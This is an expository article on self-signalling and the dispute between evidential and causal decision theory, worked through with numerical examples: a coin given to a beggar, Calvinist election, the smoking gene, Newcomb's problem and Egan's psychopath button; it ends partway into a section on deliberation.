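# When a choice reveals the chooser: how an act changes beliefs about one's own type, about similar people and about where one is, and how others judge it

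## How a choice can carry news about the person who makes it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Most decision theorists value an act by its consequences, such as the money it earns or the harm it prevents. But people can also draw conclusions from an act about the person who chose it. A woman who gives a beggar a coin makes him slightly richer and also produces evidence about herself. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long argued over whether such evidence is ever a reason to give.

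Giving a coin to a beggar can be evidence of several things. One is what kind of person the giver is. Loewenstein (2019) uses this example in *George Loewenstein Recommends “Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making”*, and points out that if a generous person would give and a selfish one would not, a person can signal generosity by giving. The gift is also evidence of what onlookers will think of the giver and of what similar people do. If the next person down the street feels much the same on seeing a beggar, her gift makes it more likely that this person gives too, even if neither ever sees the other. In contrived cases, the gift is also evidence of where she is. Suppose somebody copies passers-by, puts the copies in replicas of the street, and makes more copies of generous people than of selfish ones. A giver who knows this has some reason to suspect that she is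 a copy.

### Type, prior and posterior

Economists call the hidden characteristic behind the gift the giver's type. A type is a fixed trait, value, ability or disposition that affects what a person does and that nobody can observe directly. In *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of economic research on how people see themselves, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) write it as a parameter θ and describe it as "who the person truly is". They grant that preferences change over time, but hold θ fixed to focus on how a person's beliefs about herself change. The prior is the probability someone assigns to a type before learning what the person did, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. A person's beliefs about her own type make up her self-image, while other people's beliefs about it make up her social image.

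Bénabou and Henkel also use a separate variable for the situation, such as how much an act helps others. A person who walks past the beggar may be hard-hearted, or she may think that a coin will not help him. An onlooker who cannot tell which should draw a weaker conclusion about her character from the refusal.

According to the theory of self-signalling, people act partly to get good news about themselves. Loewenstein says the theory's fundamental psychological assumption is that people don't know their own type and have to guess at it. This assumption goes back to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people have no direct access to many of their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. Bem played people a recording of a man praising a dull task. He told some of them that the man had been paid 20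 dollars for his praise and others that he had been paid one dollar. Those who heard of the smaller payment thought the man liked the task more, which matched how participants in the original experiment, who had been paid the same sums, rated the task themselves. The match makes it plausible that people could produce such self-reports just by reasoning as an outsider would, but it leaves open whether they also have something else to go on.

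The theory only requires people to be unsure of their own motives some of the time. Bénabou and Henkel note that if a person later remembers perfectly what she felt and believed when she acted, she learns nothing about herself from the act, because she already knows what it would reveal. The act becomes informative once she forgets some of those feelings and beliefs but still remembers what she did. A woman who remembers giving the coin, but not quite why, has to infer her reasons from the fact that she gave it.

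### Two formulas

Whether the giver should let any of this weigh with her depends on how she computes the value of an act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the two main answers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by

V(A) = Σ P(s|A) · u(A, s)

Here A is the act, s runs over the possible states of the world, u(A, s) is how good things are for the agent if she does A and s obtains, and P(s|A) is the probability of s on the supposition that she does A. The rule amounts to choosing the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by

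U(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A, s)

where the states s have to be things that the act cannot affect. The formulas differ only in the probability. Under EDT it varies with the act whenever the act is evidence about s, whatever the reason for the connection. In CDT, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, the dependence on the option is "causal rather than merely evidential".

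In most choices, evidential and causal reasoning recommend the same act. The textbook example is a student who reasons that she will have more fun if she does not study, whether she passes her exam or fails it, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying helps her pass. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not, and her utilities are 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Then V(study) is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and V(don't study) is 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6. A causal reasoner gets the same ranking differently. She cannot use "I will pass" as a state, since studying affects it. Her states must be facts that are already settled, such as how hard the exam is and how fast she learns, and she treats passing as a result of the act. Both methods favor studying because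 the link between studying and passing is causal.

The formulas come apart when the link has another origin. Bovens, in *A Response to Prelec*, borrows an example from Judea Pearl's work on causal networks and adds a bush. In California it rains in winter, and people run their sprinklers in summer. Rain and sprinkler together are certain to make the bush flower; rain alone gives it a chance of 5/6, the sprinkler alone 1/6, and neither gives it none. Someone who sees a sprinkler running infers that it is summer and puts the bush's chances at about 1/6. Someone who sees it standing idle infers winter, and says 5/6. So a running sprinkler is bad news for the bush, to the tune of 2/3. But turning the sprinkler on raises the bush's chances by 1/6 in either season. Pearl's terms for the two attitudes are observing and intervening. In computing V, an agent treats her own act as one more observation;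 in computing U, she treats it as an intervention. (If she has a calendar, the sprinkler has nothing to teach her about the season, and the formulas agree again.)

Bovens thinks that in a set-up as simple as this one, a rational agent turns the sprinkler on. Defenders of CDT would agree, on the ground that the point of choosing is to bring about good things rather than to receive good news. In its favor, EDT does not need the notion of a cause, which Bertrand Russell wanted to expel from philosophy, and an act's V is simply how desirable the act is to the agent. A follower of CDT has to accept that rational people sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts.

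### The beggar in numbers

Suppose that half of all passers-by are generous, that generous people give to a beggar with probability 0.8, and that the others give with probability 0.3. Out of 100 passers-by, 50 are generous and 40 of these give. Of the other 50, 15 give. So 40 of the 55 givers are generous, or 0.727, and 10 of the 45 who refuse are generous, or 0.222. A passer-by who doesn't know whether she is generous, and has only her act as evidence, should raise her probability of being generous from 0.5 to 0.727 if she gives and lower it to 0.222 if she refuses.

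Refusing changes her belief more than giving does (0.278 down against 0.227 up) because refusals are a little rarer. The changes cancel out across the whole group, because 55 people at 0.727 and 45 at 0.222 still average 0.5. If generous people always gave and the others never did, as in Loewenstein's version, a single act would show which type she is. If both groups gave equally often, the act would be no evidence of her type.

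The prior matters as much. If a woman is already 99% sure of her generosity, giving raises that to 99.6% and refusing lowers it to 96.6%. The difference is only three percentage points, compared with fifty for the undecided woman. This fits a remark by Bénabou and Henkel that people with the most insecure identities, such as adolescents, recent immigrants and new converts, are often the most zealous in affirming them. Other explanations are possible, such as a new convert's need to convince the congregation.

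So far, the choice affects only beliefs. Whether it also gives the person a reason to act depends on what they value. We can compare three cases, each assigning a value of 100 to a different thing. We leave out the cost of the coin and the good it does the beggar, because both theories count these in the same way.

| What has the value | V(give) and V(refuse) | U(give) and U(refuse) |
|---|---|---|
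| Being generous | 72.7 and 22.2 | 50 and 50 |
| Believing oneself generous | 72.7 and 22.2 | 72.7 and 22.2 |
| Onlookers' belief that one is generous, for which they pay | 72.7 and 22.2 | 72.7 and 22.2 |

In the first case, the woman wants to be generous, and having the trait is worth 100 to her. Under EDT, giving beats refusing by 50.5, because a giver is 50.5 percentage points more likely than a refuser to have the trait, so she should give the coin even if it is worth 50 to her. Under CDT, the advantage is zero. Her type is fixed before she reaches the beggar, so it counts as a state in the causal formula and has the same probability whether she gives or refuses. The advantage would be zero whatever her prior. If she put the probability that she is generous at 0.9 instead of 0.5, both acts would have a value of 90.

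Now suppose that what she enjoys is the belief, and that the enjoyment is proportional to its strength, up to 100 for certainty. Giving brings her belief to 0.727 and refusing brings it to 0.222, and it does so whether or not she is in fact generous. The change in belief is an effect of the act, as much as the beggar's extra coin is. A causal reasoner has to count it, and gets the same 50.5 that an evidential reasoner gets. (Proportionality is a convenience. If she only cared about thinking it more likely than not that she is generous, giving would be worth the full 100 and refusing nothing, under either theory.)

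Bénabou and Henkel list reasons why such a belief might be valuable. It may simply be pleasant, as self-esteem, or let a person look forward to what her qualities will bring her. It may also keep her going when her willpower is weak, or make her more convincing to others, since people persuade more easily when they are persuaded themselves. In each case the benefit results from the act. Bovens concedes a similar point to the economist Drazen Prelec, whose model adds the pleasure or pain of what an act reveals to the ordinary value of its consequences. Bovens holds that a fixed trait gives a rational agent no reason to act. But he accepts that once a causal network includes the agent's later state of mind, it can be rational to refrain from an act that would disturb her peace of mind.

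He adds that real characters are often less fixed than they are in the models. If each gift makes the giver a little more generous in future, the act causes some of the value of being generous, and CDT counts that part. A gift that raised the chance of being generous later by 0.05 would add 5 points to the value CDT assigns to giving. But the trait would then no longer be a type in the sense used here.

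The main difference between onlookers and the giver's later self is that onlookers have to be there to see the gift. Suppose a neighbour who sees it will offer trust or business worth up to 100, in proportion to her belief that the giver is generous. A giver who wants the neighbour's custom has the same 50.5 to gain under both theories, but nothing to gain from this source if nobody is watching. Self-image can still motivate her when she is alone, which is why Bénabou and Henkel expect it to shape private decisions. Both figures assume that the rates of 0.8 and 0.3 stay fixed. If people who are not generous start giving for the sake of their image, those rates will change and a gift will be weaker evidence of generosity.

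A small change to the example can move it to another row of the table without the reader noticing. Suppose an uncle takes the neighbour's place. He is an excellent judge of character, and years ago he left the niece 100 in his will if he found her generous. He will never hear about the beggar. Her gift is still good news about the will, worth 50.5 under EDT, but it can no longer bring her any of the money, so it is worth nothing under CDT. Newcomb's problem has the same structure: a predictor has filled a box or left it empty before the agent chooses. Philosophers have disagreed about that problem for more than fifty years.

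Effects on image are ordinary effects, so a causal reasoner can care about them as much as anyone. The theories differ only when the value lies in something the act reveals but does not cause, such as the giver's own generosity, the unseen gifts of people like her, or whether she is a copy.

It can be hard to tell which of these a person values, since someone who wants to be generous will usually also be pleased to think that she is. To separate the two, suppose that the street is empty and the giver knows that within the hour she will lose all memory of the beggar. If she values the belief, giving now lets her enjoy it for an hour at most, and both theories assign the gift a correspondingly lower value. If she values the trait, V(give) still exceeds V(refuse) by 50.5. A follower of EDT would then give for the sake of a trait that her gift did not cause and that she will soon have no evidence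 for. Causal theorists find this absurd, but an evidential theorist can answer that the giver wanted to be generous, whether or not she would remember it.

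## The Calvinist believer and the smoking gene

John Calvin taught that God chose, before anyone was born, whom he would save (the elect) and whom he would condemn, and that nothing a person does can change that choice. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, quotes Calvin's statement that election is "totally irrespective of human merit" and remarks that the message seems to be to relax. But Calvinists worked hard and lived strictly, and in Calvin's Geneva the authorities regulated even dress and haircuts.

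The sociologist Max Weber tried to explain this in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. In his view, believers knew that good works could not earn salvation but needed them "as a sign of election". Works were a means "of getting rid of the fear of damnation". The Calvinist's efforts created his conviction that he was saved.

This is a claim about motive. Weber's believer works because working makes him less afraid. The work causes this relief, so both theories count it as a benefit, just as they count the coin-giver's better opinion of herself.

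Weber also explains why believers had to be good all the time. A Catholic could make up for a bad hour with good works, but the Calvinist, Weber writes, "could not hope to atone for hours of weakness" in this way. If works are signs of election, one lapse can outweigh many good acts. Suppose that the elect resist 99 temptations in 100, and that the others resist 70. Each temptation resisted then multiplies a believer's odds of being elect by 99/70, or about 1.4, while each lapse divides them by 30, so a believer must resist about ten temptations to make up for one lapse. If the elect never lapse at all, a single lapse proves damnation, whatever the believer does later. Prelec adds that as conduct becomes more regular, deviations are easier to spot, which makes conduct more regular still.

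Believers may also have reasons other than fear to behave well. They may live in a city that regulates even haircuts, and a reputation for piety is useful among the pious. But unlike the fear, these reasons no longer apply when nobody is watching.

The harder case for decision theory is a believer who wants to be saved and cares little about her peace of mind in the meantime. Her good works are evidence that she will be saved, but they do not cause it. Philosophers usually argue about this kind of problem using two other examples, the smoking gene and Newcomb's problem, and her case has something in common with each.

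### The smoking gene

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, promoted the theory that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The theory is false, but suppose that an agent believes it. Smoking gives her pleasure worth 5. Everyone with the gene gets cancer, which is a harm of 100, and nobody else does. She puts the probability of having the gene at 0.8 if she smokes and at 0.2 if she abstains. Then

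V(smoke) = 5 − 0.8 · 100 = −75

V(abstain) = −0.2 · 100 = −20

and under EDT she should abstain. For the causal calculation, let p be her probability of having the gene before she decides. Then U(smoke) is 5 − 100p and U(abstain) is −100p, so smoking is better by 5 whatever p is. She either has the gene or lacks it, and the cigarette is pleasant in both cases.

Most people think the causal answer is right in this case. Abstaining would deprive the agent of a pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. Stalnaker (1980) wrote in *Letter to David Lewis* that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. The letter, sent in 1972, also contains an early version of the causal formula. The philosopher David Lewis later made the ostrich comparison a standard charge against EDT, which he accused of "managing the news".

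Stalnaker also considered a man who is unsure which theory of smoking is true. Under CDT, he should count only the part of the correlation that he thinks is causal. In our figures, smokers are 60 percentage points more likely than abstainers to get cancer. If he gives probability q to the hypothesis that smoking causes this whole difference, his expected harm from smoking is 60q and his pleasure from it is 5. He should therefore abstain if q exceeds one in twelve. So the two decision theories lead to different choices only for someone who is nearly certain that smoking does not cause cancer, as the tobacco companies claimed.

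### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the other example in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in a 1969 essay that began the academic literature on the problem.

An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted hers. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both or to decide by tossing a coin. She knows all this.

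| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor need not be very good for the problem to arise. Suppose that it is right 75% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Then

V(one box) = 0.75 · $1,000,000 = $750,000

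V(both) = 0.25 · $1,001,000 + 0.75 · $1,000 = $251,000

Under EDT she should take one box, as she should at any accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, the probability that the million is there does not depend on her choice, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

Nozick observed that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly on what it is. After Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column, Nozick went through the readers' letters, and Gardner published Nozick's findings in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letter-writers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought the predictor could not exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a 2020 survey,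 with 39% favoring taking both boxes and 31% favoring taking one.

### The case for taking both

The main argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it turns out better in every state of the world. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, as it did for the student who decided not to study because she would have more fun whether she passed or failed. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought that it also goes wrong in Newcomb's problem. They held that one may use it only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the contents of the opaque box are not independent of the choice. Nozick had formulated this rule in 1969 and then rejected it because of the following case.

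Nozick describes a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards the life of a scholar. T had neither. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer to be a scholar. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because ballplayers are less likely to be sons of S. The man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. Nozick concludes that dominance applies as long as the acts do not influence the states, even if they are evidence about them.

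He was careful about how much this proves. An easy case does not by itself settle a similar hard one, because whatever makes one easy and the other hard may also change the right answer. Defenders of EDT later found such a difference. The would-be scholar already knows that he is drawn to scholarship, so he has had most of the bad news before he chooses.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend of the agent saw the predictor fill the boxes and has promised to signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal that she should take both boxes, whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a well-informed adviser would tell her, even if she gets no signal or has no such friend.

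The textbook also sets an exercise that raises a problem for EDT. The predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. Under both theories, she should take both boxes once she has seen the contents, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the opaque box empty. With our 75% predictor, an agent who follows EDT values looking at $251,000, and paying and then taking one box at $650,000. She therefore pays $100,000 to avoid free information about what is in the box.

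One-boxers can question the conditionals on which dominance relies. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that an agent should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Two-boxers answer by holding the past fixed: if she took one box, she would get whatever is already there. But we do sometimes reason from an imagined act to a different past. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who got up at eight. If we know that he is obsessive about his eight hours of sleep, we may accept that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Similarly, one might say that if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would be rich. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, took up these conditionals from the one-boxing side. *Two-boxing is irrational* concedes that Gibbard and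 Harper can stipulate the reading they want. That seems right, but two-boxers then need a reason why rational choice should follow that reading, and the usual reason, that we cannot influence the past, only returns to the original dispute.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers have a simpler argument. Almost everyone who takes one box from a good predictor leaves with a million, and almost everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, as saying that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

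Two-boxers deny that the comparison is fair. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers like him never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't in their boxes when they chose. He cites Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will do well. The textbook compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than people in economy, though nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. A one-boxer who finds a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and she took the smaller sum. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, similarly argued that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs open to one person.

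The business-class comparison is a weak objection to EDT. A passenger knows her bank balance before she buys a ticket, so she learns nothing about it from buying one. The agent in front of the boxes has no comparable knowledge before choosing.

Lewis did not think that his reply should convince the other side. He asks whether a one-boxer must grant that a predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. The test case is a predictor that puts a million in the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. If it predicts well and announces this policy, choosing that way becomes excellent news and therefore rational by EDT's standards, so the policy is contradictory. Followers of EDT can miss a fortune only by surprise, whereas two-boxers can foresee missing it, and Lewis admits that he and his friends "did not plead surprise".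 One-boxers may therefore go on treating their wealth as evidence that they are right without contradicting themselves, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

The philosopher Huw Price challenges it with a case that puts pressure on Lewis's own views. In Price (2011), *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, God offers a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. Going by the chances, heads is worth $50 and tails $25. But Satan, who can see the future and doesn't lie, adds that when the agent bets on this coin, it lands tails 99% of the time. Going by Satan's figure, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50.

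Lewis held elsewhere that trustworthy news from the future should override what we know about chances, which favors betting on tails. But if the agent may also decline to bet, Satan's information is only about what happens if she bets. Lewis's version of CDT excludes information that depends on the act in this way, so it favors heads. Lewis knew of such cases and said that his theory did not cover them. Price objects that this excludes the cases that matter most to the dispute.

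A causal theorist could say that a coin which behaves like this is not fair, or that the bet somehow affects it. Price would welcome the second answer. He proposes that we tie causation to the evidence of a deliberating agent, so that an outcome counts as depending on her act whenever the act really is evidence for it from her own point of view. In the more supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem she should then take one box, even under CDT. In realistic cases like the smoking gene, Price sides with the causal theorists. His proposal matches what many people want to say about the two examples, but accepting it means granting that a choice can affect a box that somebody closed yesterday, in a sense of "affect" that most two-boxers will find too weak.

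Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT is a theory for ostriches but think he picked the wrong example. They point out that several rival theories also favor one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with managing the news. If they are right, two-boxers cannot conclude that someone has confused signs with causes just because she takes one box.

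### The tickle defence

The smoking gene looks worse for EDT than Newcomb's problem does, because hardly anyone wants to defend abstaining. The standard defense of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in 1982, is that it does not favor abstaining once we account for everything the agent knows.

A gene can lead someone to smoke only by working through something in her mind, such as a craving, which she can feel. In an imaginary group of 1,600 people, half have the gene. Of those who have it, 90% feel the craving, compared with 10% of the rest. Of those who feel the craving, seven in eight smoke, compared with one in eight of the others. The gene affects who smokes only through the craving.

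| | Smokers | of whom carriers | Abstainers | of whom carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the craving | 700 | 630 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Feel no craving | 100 | 10 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

The bottom row contains the probabilities we began with. They would be the right ones for an agent who knew nothing about herself except whether she smoked. But our agent knows whether she has the craving before she decides. If she has it, her probability of carrying the gene is 0.9 whether she smokes or abstains, so V(smoke) is 5 − 90 = −85 and V(abstain) is −90. If she has no craving, the values are −5 and −10, provided she would still enjoy the cigarette. Either way, smoking is better by 5, and EDT agrees with CDT.

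The craving screens off smoking from the gene, meaning that, given the craving, smoking carries no further information about the gene. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, represents this in a causal diagram with one arrow from the gene to cancer and another from the gene to smoking. The craving, or "tickle", lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the gene. Feeling the craving is terrible news for the agent, but giving up cigarettes won't make it any less likely that she has the gene.

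Vassend suspects that this makes EDT a copy of CDT. An agent must know which facts lie on the causal path to know which to hold fixed, and EDT was supposed to do without causes. EDT's defenders can answer that the agent is only using all her evidence, as anyone should, and that the craving is part of that evidence. This answer is good only if she has that evidence, and it can fail in two ways.

One problem for the tickle defence is that people may be poor judges of their own motives. Stalnaker's smoker has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition that goes with cancer. Only the bottom row of the table applies to him, so under EDT he should abstain. Even a small error rate can be enough to bring back this result. Suppose that our agent misreads her own state once in a hundred times, reporting a craving when she has none or the reverse, and that her behavior follows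 the real craving as before. If she thinks that she has the craving, her probability of carrying the gene is 89.9% if she smokes and 84.7% if she abstains. This difference of just over five percentage points outweighs a pleasure of 5, so she should again abstain, though only just. When the harm is twenty times the pleasure, the tickle defence needs very accurate introspection.

Self-signalling depends on this kind of ignorance. Prelec, who applies Calvinism to a smoker trying to quit, describes characteristics that people cannot discover by introspection at all. To the extent that he and Bem are right about us, our acts remain evidence about our types, and the tickle defence does not make EDT agree with CDT.

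The defence can also fail for someone who knows her desires perfectly, if the hidden trait affects how she acts on them. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem notices that she is inclined to take both boxes. If the predictor went by that inclination alone, it screens off her choice from the prediction, and EDT favors taking both. But Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that the predictor may also have considered whether she follows through on her inclinations. Then a last-minute change of mind gives her evidence about the contents of the box that none of her earlier feelings gave her.

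*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which most people who take both boxes carry a certain gene, and one-boxers do not. The predictor has looked only at the agent's DNA and has put the million in the opaque box if the gene is absent. The post's author presumes that most readers of the forum LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, would still take one box. Yet this case has the same structure as the smoking gene, since a fixed fact about the agent's body causes both her behavior and her fortune. Here, though, the gene works on the decision itself, perhaps by making arguments from dominance seem convincing. If so, finding them convincing is part of the evidence that she carries the gene. But she doesn't know where her reasoning will end up until she stops deliberating.

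### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, proposed a different repair in 1983. He distinguished deciding to do something from doing it. As Vassend puts it, the agent in Newcomb's problem has to condition on having decided on an option. She asks whether the act still looks best, supposing that this is her final decision. If it does, the decision is ratifiable, and a rational agent should make only ratifiable decisions.

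Suppose she has decided to take one box. That is evidence that the million is there, and she gives it a probability of 0.75. If something made her take both after all, the prediction would be the same, because it was a prediction of her decision. Taking both would be worth $751,000 and taking one $750,000, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, the probability is 0.25. Taking both is then worth $251,000 and taking one $250,000, so that decision is ratifiable. The same test supports smoking. Given a decision to abstain, smoking has a value of −15 and abstaining −20. Given a decision to smoke, smoking has a value of −75 and abstaining −80.

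An agent who uses this rule needs a gap between the decision and the act, though she needs no special access to her cravings. If the predictor tracks what people finally do, and can foresee slips and second thoughts, the decision does not screen off the act, and the calculation no longer works. In some other problems, no option is ratifiable, or whichever option the agent leans towards starts to look worse. The rule also has a drawback for an evidential theorist, since the agent passes over good news worth $750,000 for good news worth $251,000.

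Jeffrey came to think that the agent in Newcomb's problem may not be making a genuine choice. Stern discusses a related idea of Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who treat a genuine choice as an intervention, an event independent of everything that usually inclines a person one way or the other. If the agent evaluates her options as interventions, even the evidential formula tends to favor two-boxing. Given the predictor's record, she may be almost certain that she is not intervening. But on this view, the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices, so she should choose as if she were intervening. The disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is then about what it takes to make a choice.

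### The believer's choice

The answer for the believer depends on how election affects her conduct. It may do so only through her desires. In that case, God gives the elect a love of prayer and honest work that the others lack, and each person then does as she pleases. This has the same structure as the smoking gene, except that the desire is evidence of something good. A believer who finds this love in herself already has evidence that she is elect, and one who has to force herself out of bed to pray already has evidence that she is not. Further works would give neither of them more evidence, so EDT, like CDT, permits both to sleep late if they would enjoy it.

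Election may instead shape the whole decision, including the reasoning that leads to it. A believer with no particular desire either way might reflect that her fate was settled long ago, conclude that she might as well sin, and sin. If the elect never act on that argument, then her acting on it shows that she is damned. A follower of EDT would therefore resist the argument and be good. A follower of CDT would say that the argument is sound, even if only the damned accept it.

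The closest match to this second believer's situation is the gene for two-boxing, which settles both what a person does and what she gets. Calvin's God differs from the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which puts money in the box because of what it expects the agent to do. God does not save people because he foresees their good works, since that would make salvation depend on merit. His decree comes first and their conduct follows from it.

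Neither formula reflects the difference, because neither takes into account why the trait and the reward go together. But some people's reasons for one-boxing depend on it. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that they would take one box only if the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, because they could then hope to influence it. If the predictor has not yet looked, there is a causal case for resolving to be a one-boxer. The believer cannot influence God's decision in this way, because God made it before she existed.

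Calvin's remark about merit rules out one explanation of why the elect behave well, but it leaves open whether election works through their desires or through everything they think and do. Weber says that works relieved the fear of damnation, which they could do only if the believer learned something from them. If he could already tell from his desires whether he was elect, he would have learned nothing more from a lifetime of labor. So if Weber is right about why Calvinists worked, they must either have been unable to see their own desires clearly or have believed that grace showed in what a person did with his desires.

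## The psychopath button

The smoking gene harms its carriers whether they smoke or not, so under CDT an agent can disregard what smoking would reveal about her. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case in which a causal reasoner has more trouble disregarding such evidence. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them and that he is probably not one himself. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

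Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press the button. CDT seems to favor pressing, so Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* counts the case against the theory.

Suppose that getting rid of the psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, that his own death is worth −100, and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. He gives himself a 5% chance of being a psychopath. Pressing will not change whether he is one, so under CDT he uses his present figure:

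U(press) = 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 100 = 4.5

He should therefore press. But suppose that pressing would raise his probability of being a psychopath to 0.95. Then

V(press) = 0.05 · 10 − 0.95 · 100 = −94.5

and under EDT he should leave the button alone. In general, if p is his probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 110p. He is indifferent when p is 1/11, or about 9%.

Paul believes that only a psychopath would press the button, but this is a belief about the people who press, and many psychopaths may not press. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people in Paul's position are psychopaths, and that 38 of the psychopaths and 2 of the others would press. Then 95% of those who press are psychopaths (38 of 40), compared with 1.25% of those who refrain (12 of 960). Since only 40 of the 1,000 would press, Paul should think it 4% likely that he will press if he knows nothing else about himself.

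Other figures would give much the same result. Anyone who puts his chance of being a psychopath at 5% overall and at 95% if he presses must think that the chance of his pressing is at most one in nineteen. So Paul's favourable estimate of pressing depends on his confidence that he won't do it. The value of 4.5 is a weighted average of the values he would give pressing afterwards: about 8.6 if he refrains (a 96% chance) and −94.5 if he presses (a 4% chance).

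### Why a causal reasoner should care

In the smoking case, smoking was better than abstaining by 5 whatever the probability of the gene. Here the advantage of pressing is 10 − 110p, where p is the probability that Paul is a psychopath, so it is positive when p is below 1/11 and negative when p is above it. Psychopathy harms Paul only if he presses the button. Evidence about his type is therefore evidence about the effects of pressing, which matter to a causal reasoner. The dominance argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes has no counterpart here, because pressing is better if Paul is not a psychopath and much worse if he is.

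Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, uses Lewis's ostrich comparison against Lewis's own position. Unlike the smoker, Paul can do something about the bad news, and if he disregards it he may die. Dohrn also separates two things Paul might dislike, being a psychopath and being killed. If he hates the thought of being a psychopath, quite apart from the button, refraining from pressing it doesn't help, just as refraining from smoking doesn't remove the smoking gene. Only the danger of being killed depends on what he does.

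The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) draws a broader conclusion from Egan's paper. We want a decision theory that captures the principle of doing whatever is most likely to bring about the best results, but neither EDT nor CDT seems to. EDT goes wrong in cases like the smoking gene, and CDT can recommend that Paul press the button.

The evidence for Egan's verdict is mostly that people share it. Dohrn reports informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory, who strongly agreed that Paul should not press. These polls are weak evidence, since some respondents may simply have recoiled from mass killing. To avoid that problem, we can replace the button with a pill that slightly improves most people's health but kills carriers of a certain gene. Nearly everyone who chooses to take the pill is a carrier. Refusing it still looks sensible, so the verdict probably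 does not depend on an aversion to mass killing.

In *Smokers and psychos*, Arif Ahmed argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. This is odd support for CDT, because someone who is sure that Paul should not press can use the same link to conclude that CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem too. Two-boxers who rely only on dominance can avoid that conclusion, because dominance does not apply to the button. Avoiding it is harder for those who take both boxes because they think one should always weigh fixed facts by one's present probabilities. Paul's present probability that he is a psychopath is 0.05, so by that standard he should press.

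### Leaning and leaning back

Many causal theorists reply that Egan makes Paul choose too soon. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, holds that an agent should decide only after taking in all the available evidence about what her acts would cause. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces this approach to Brian Skyrms, who treated deliberation as a process in which an agent's probabilities change as she thinks.

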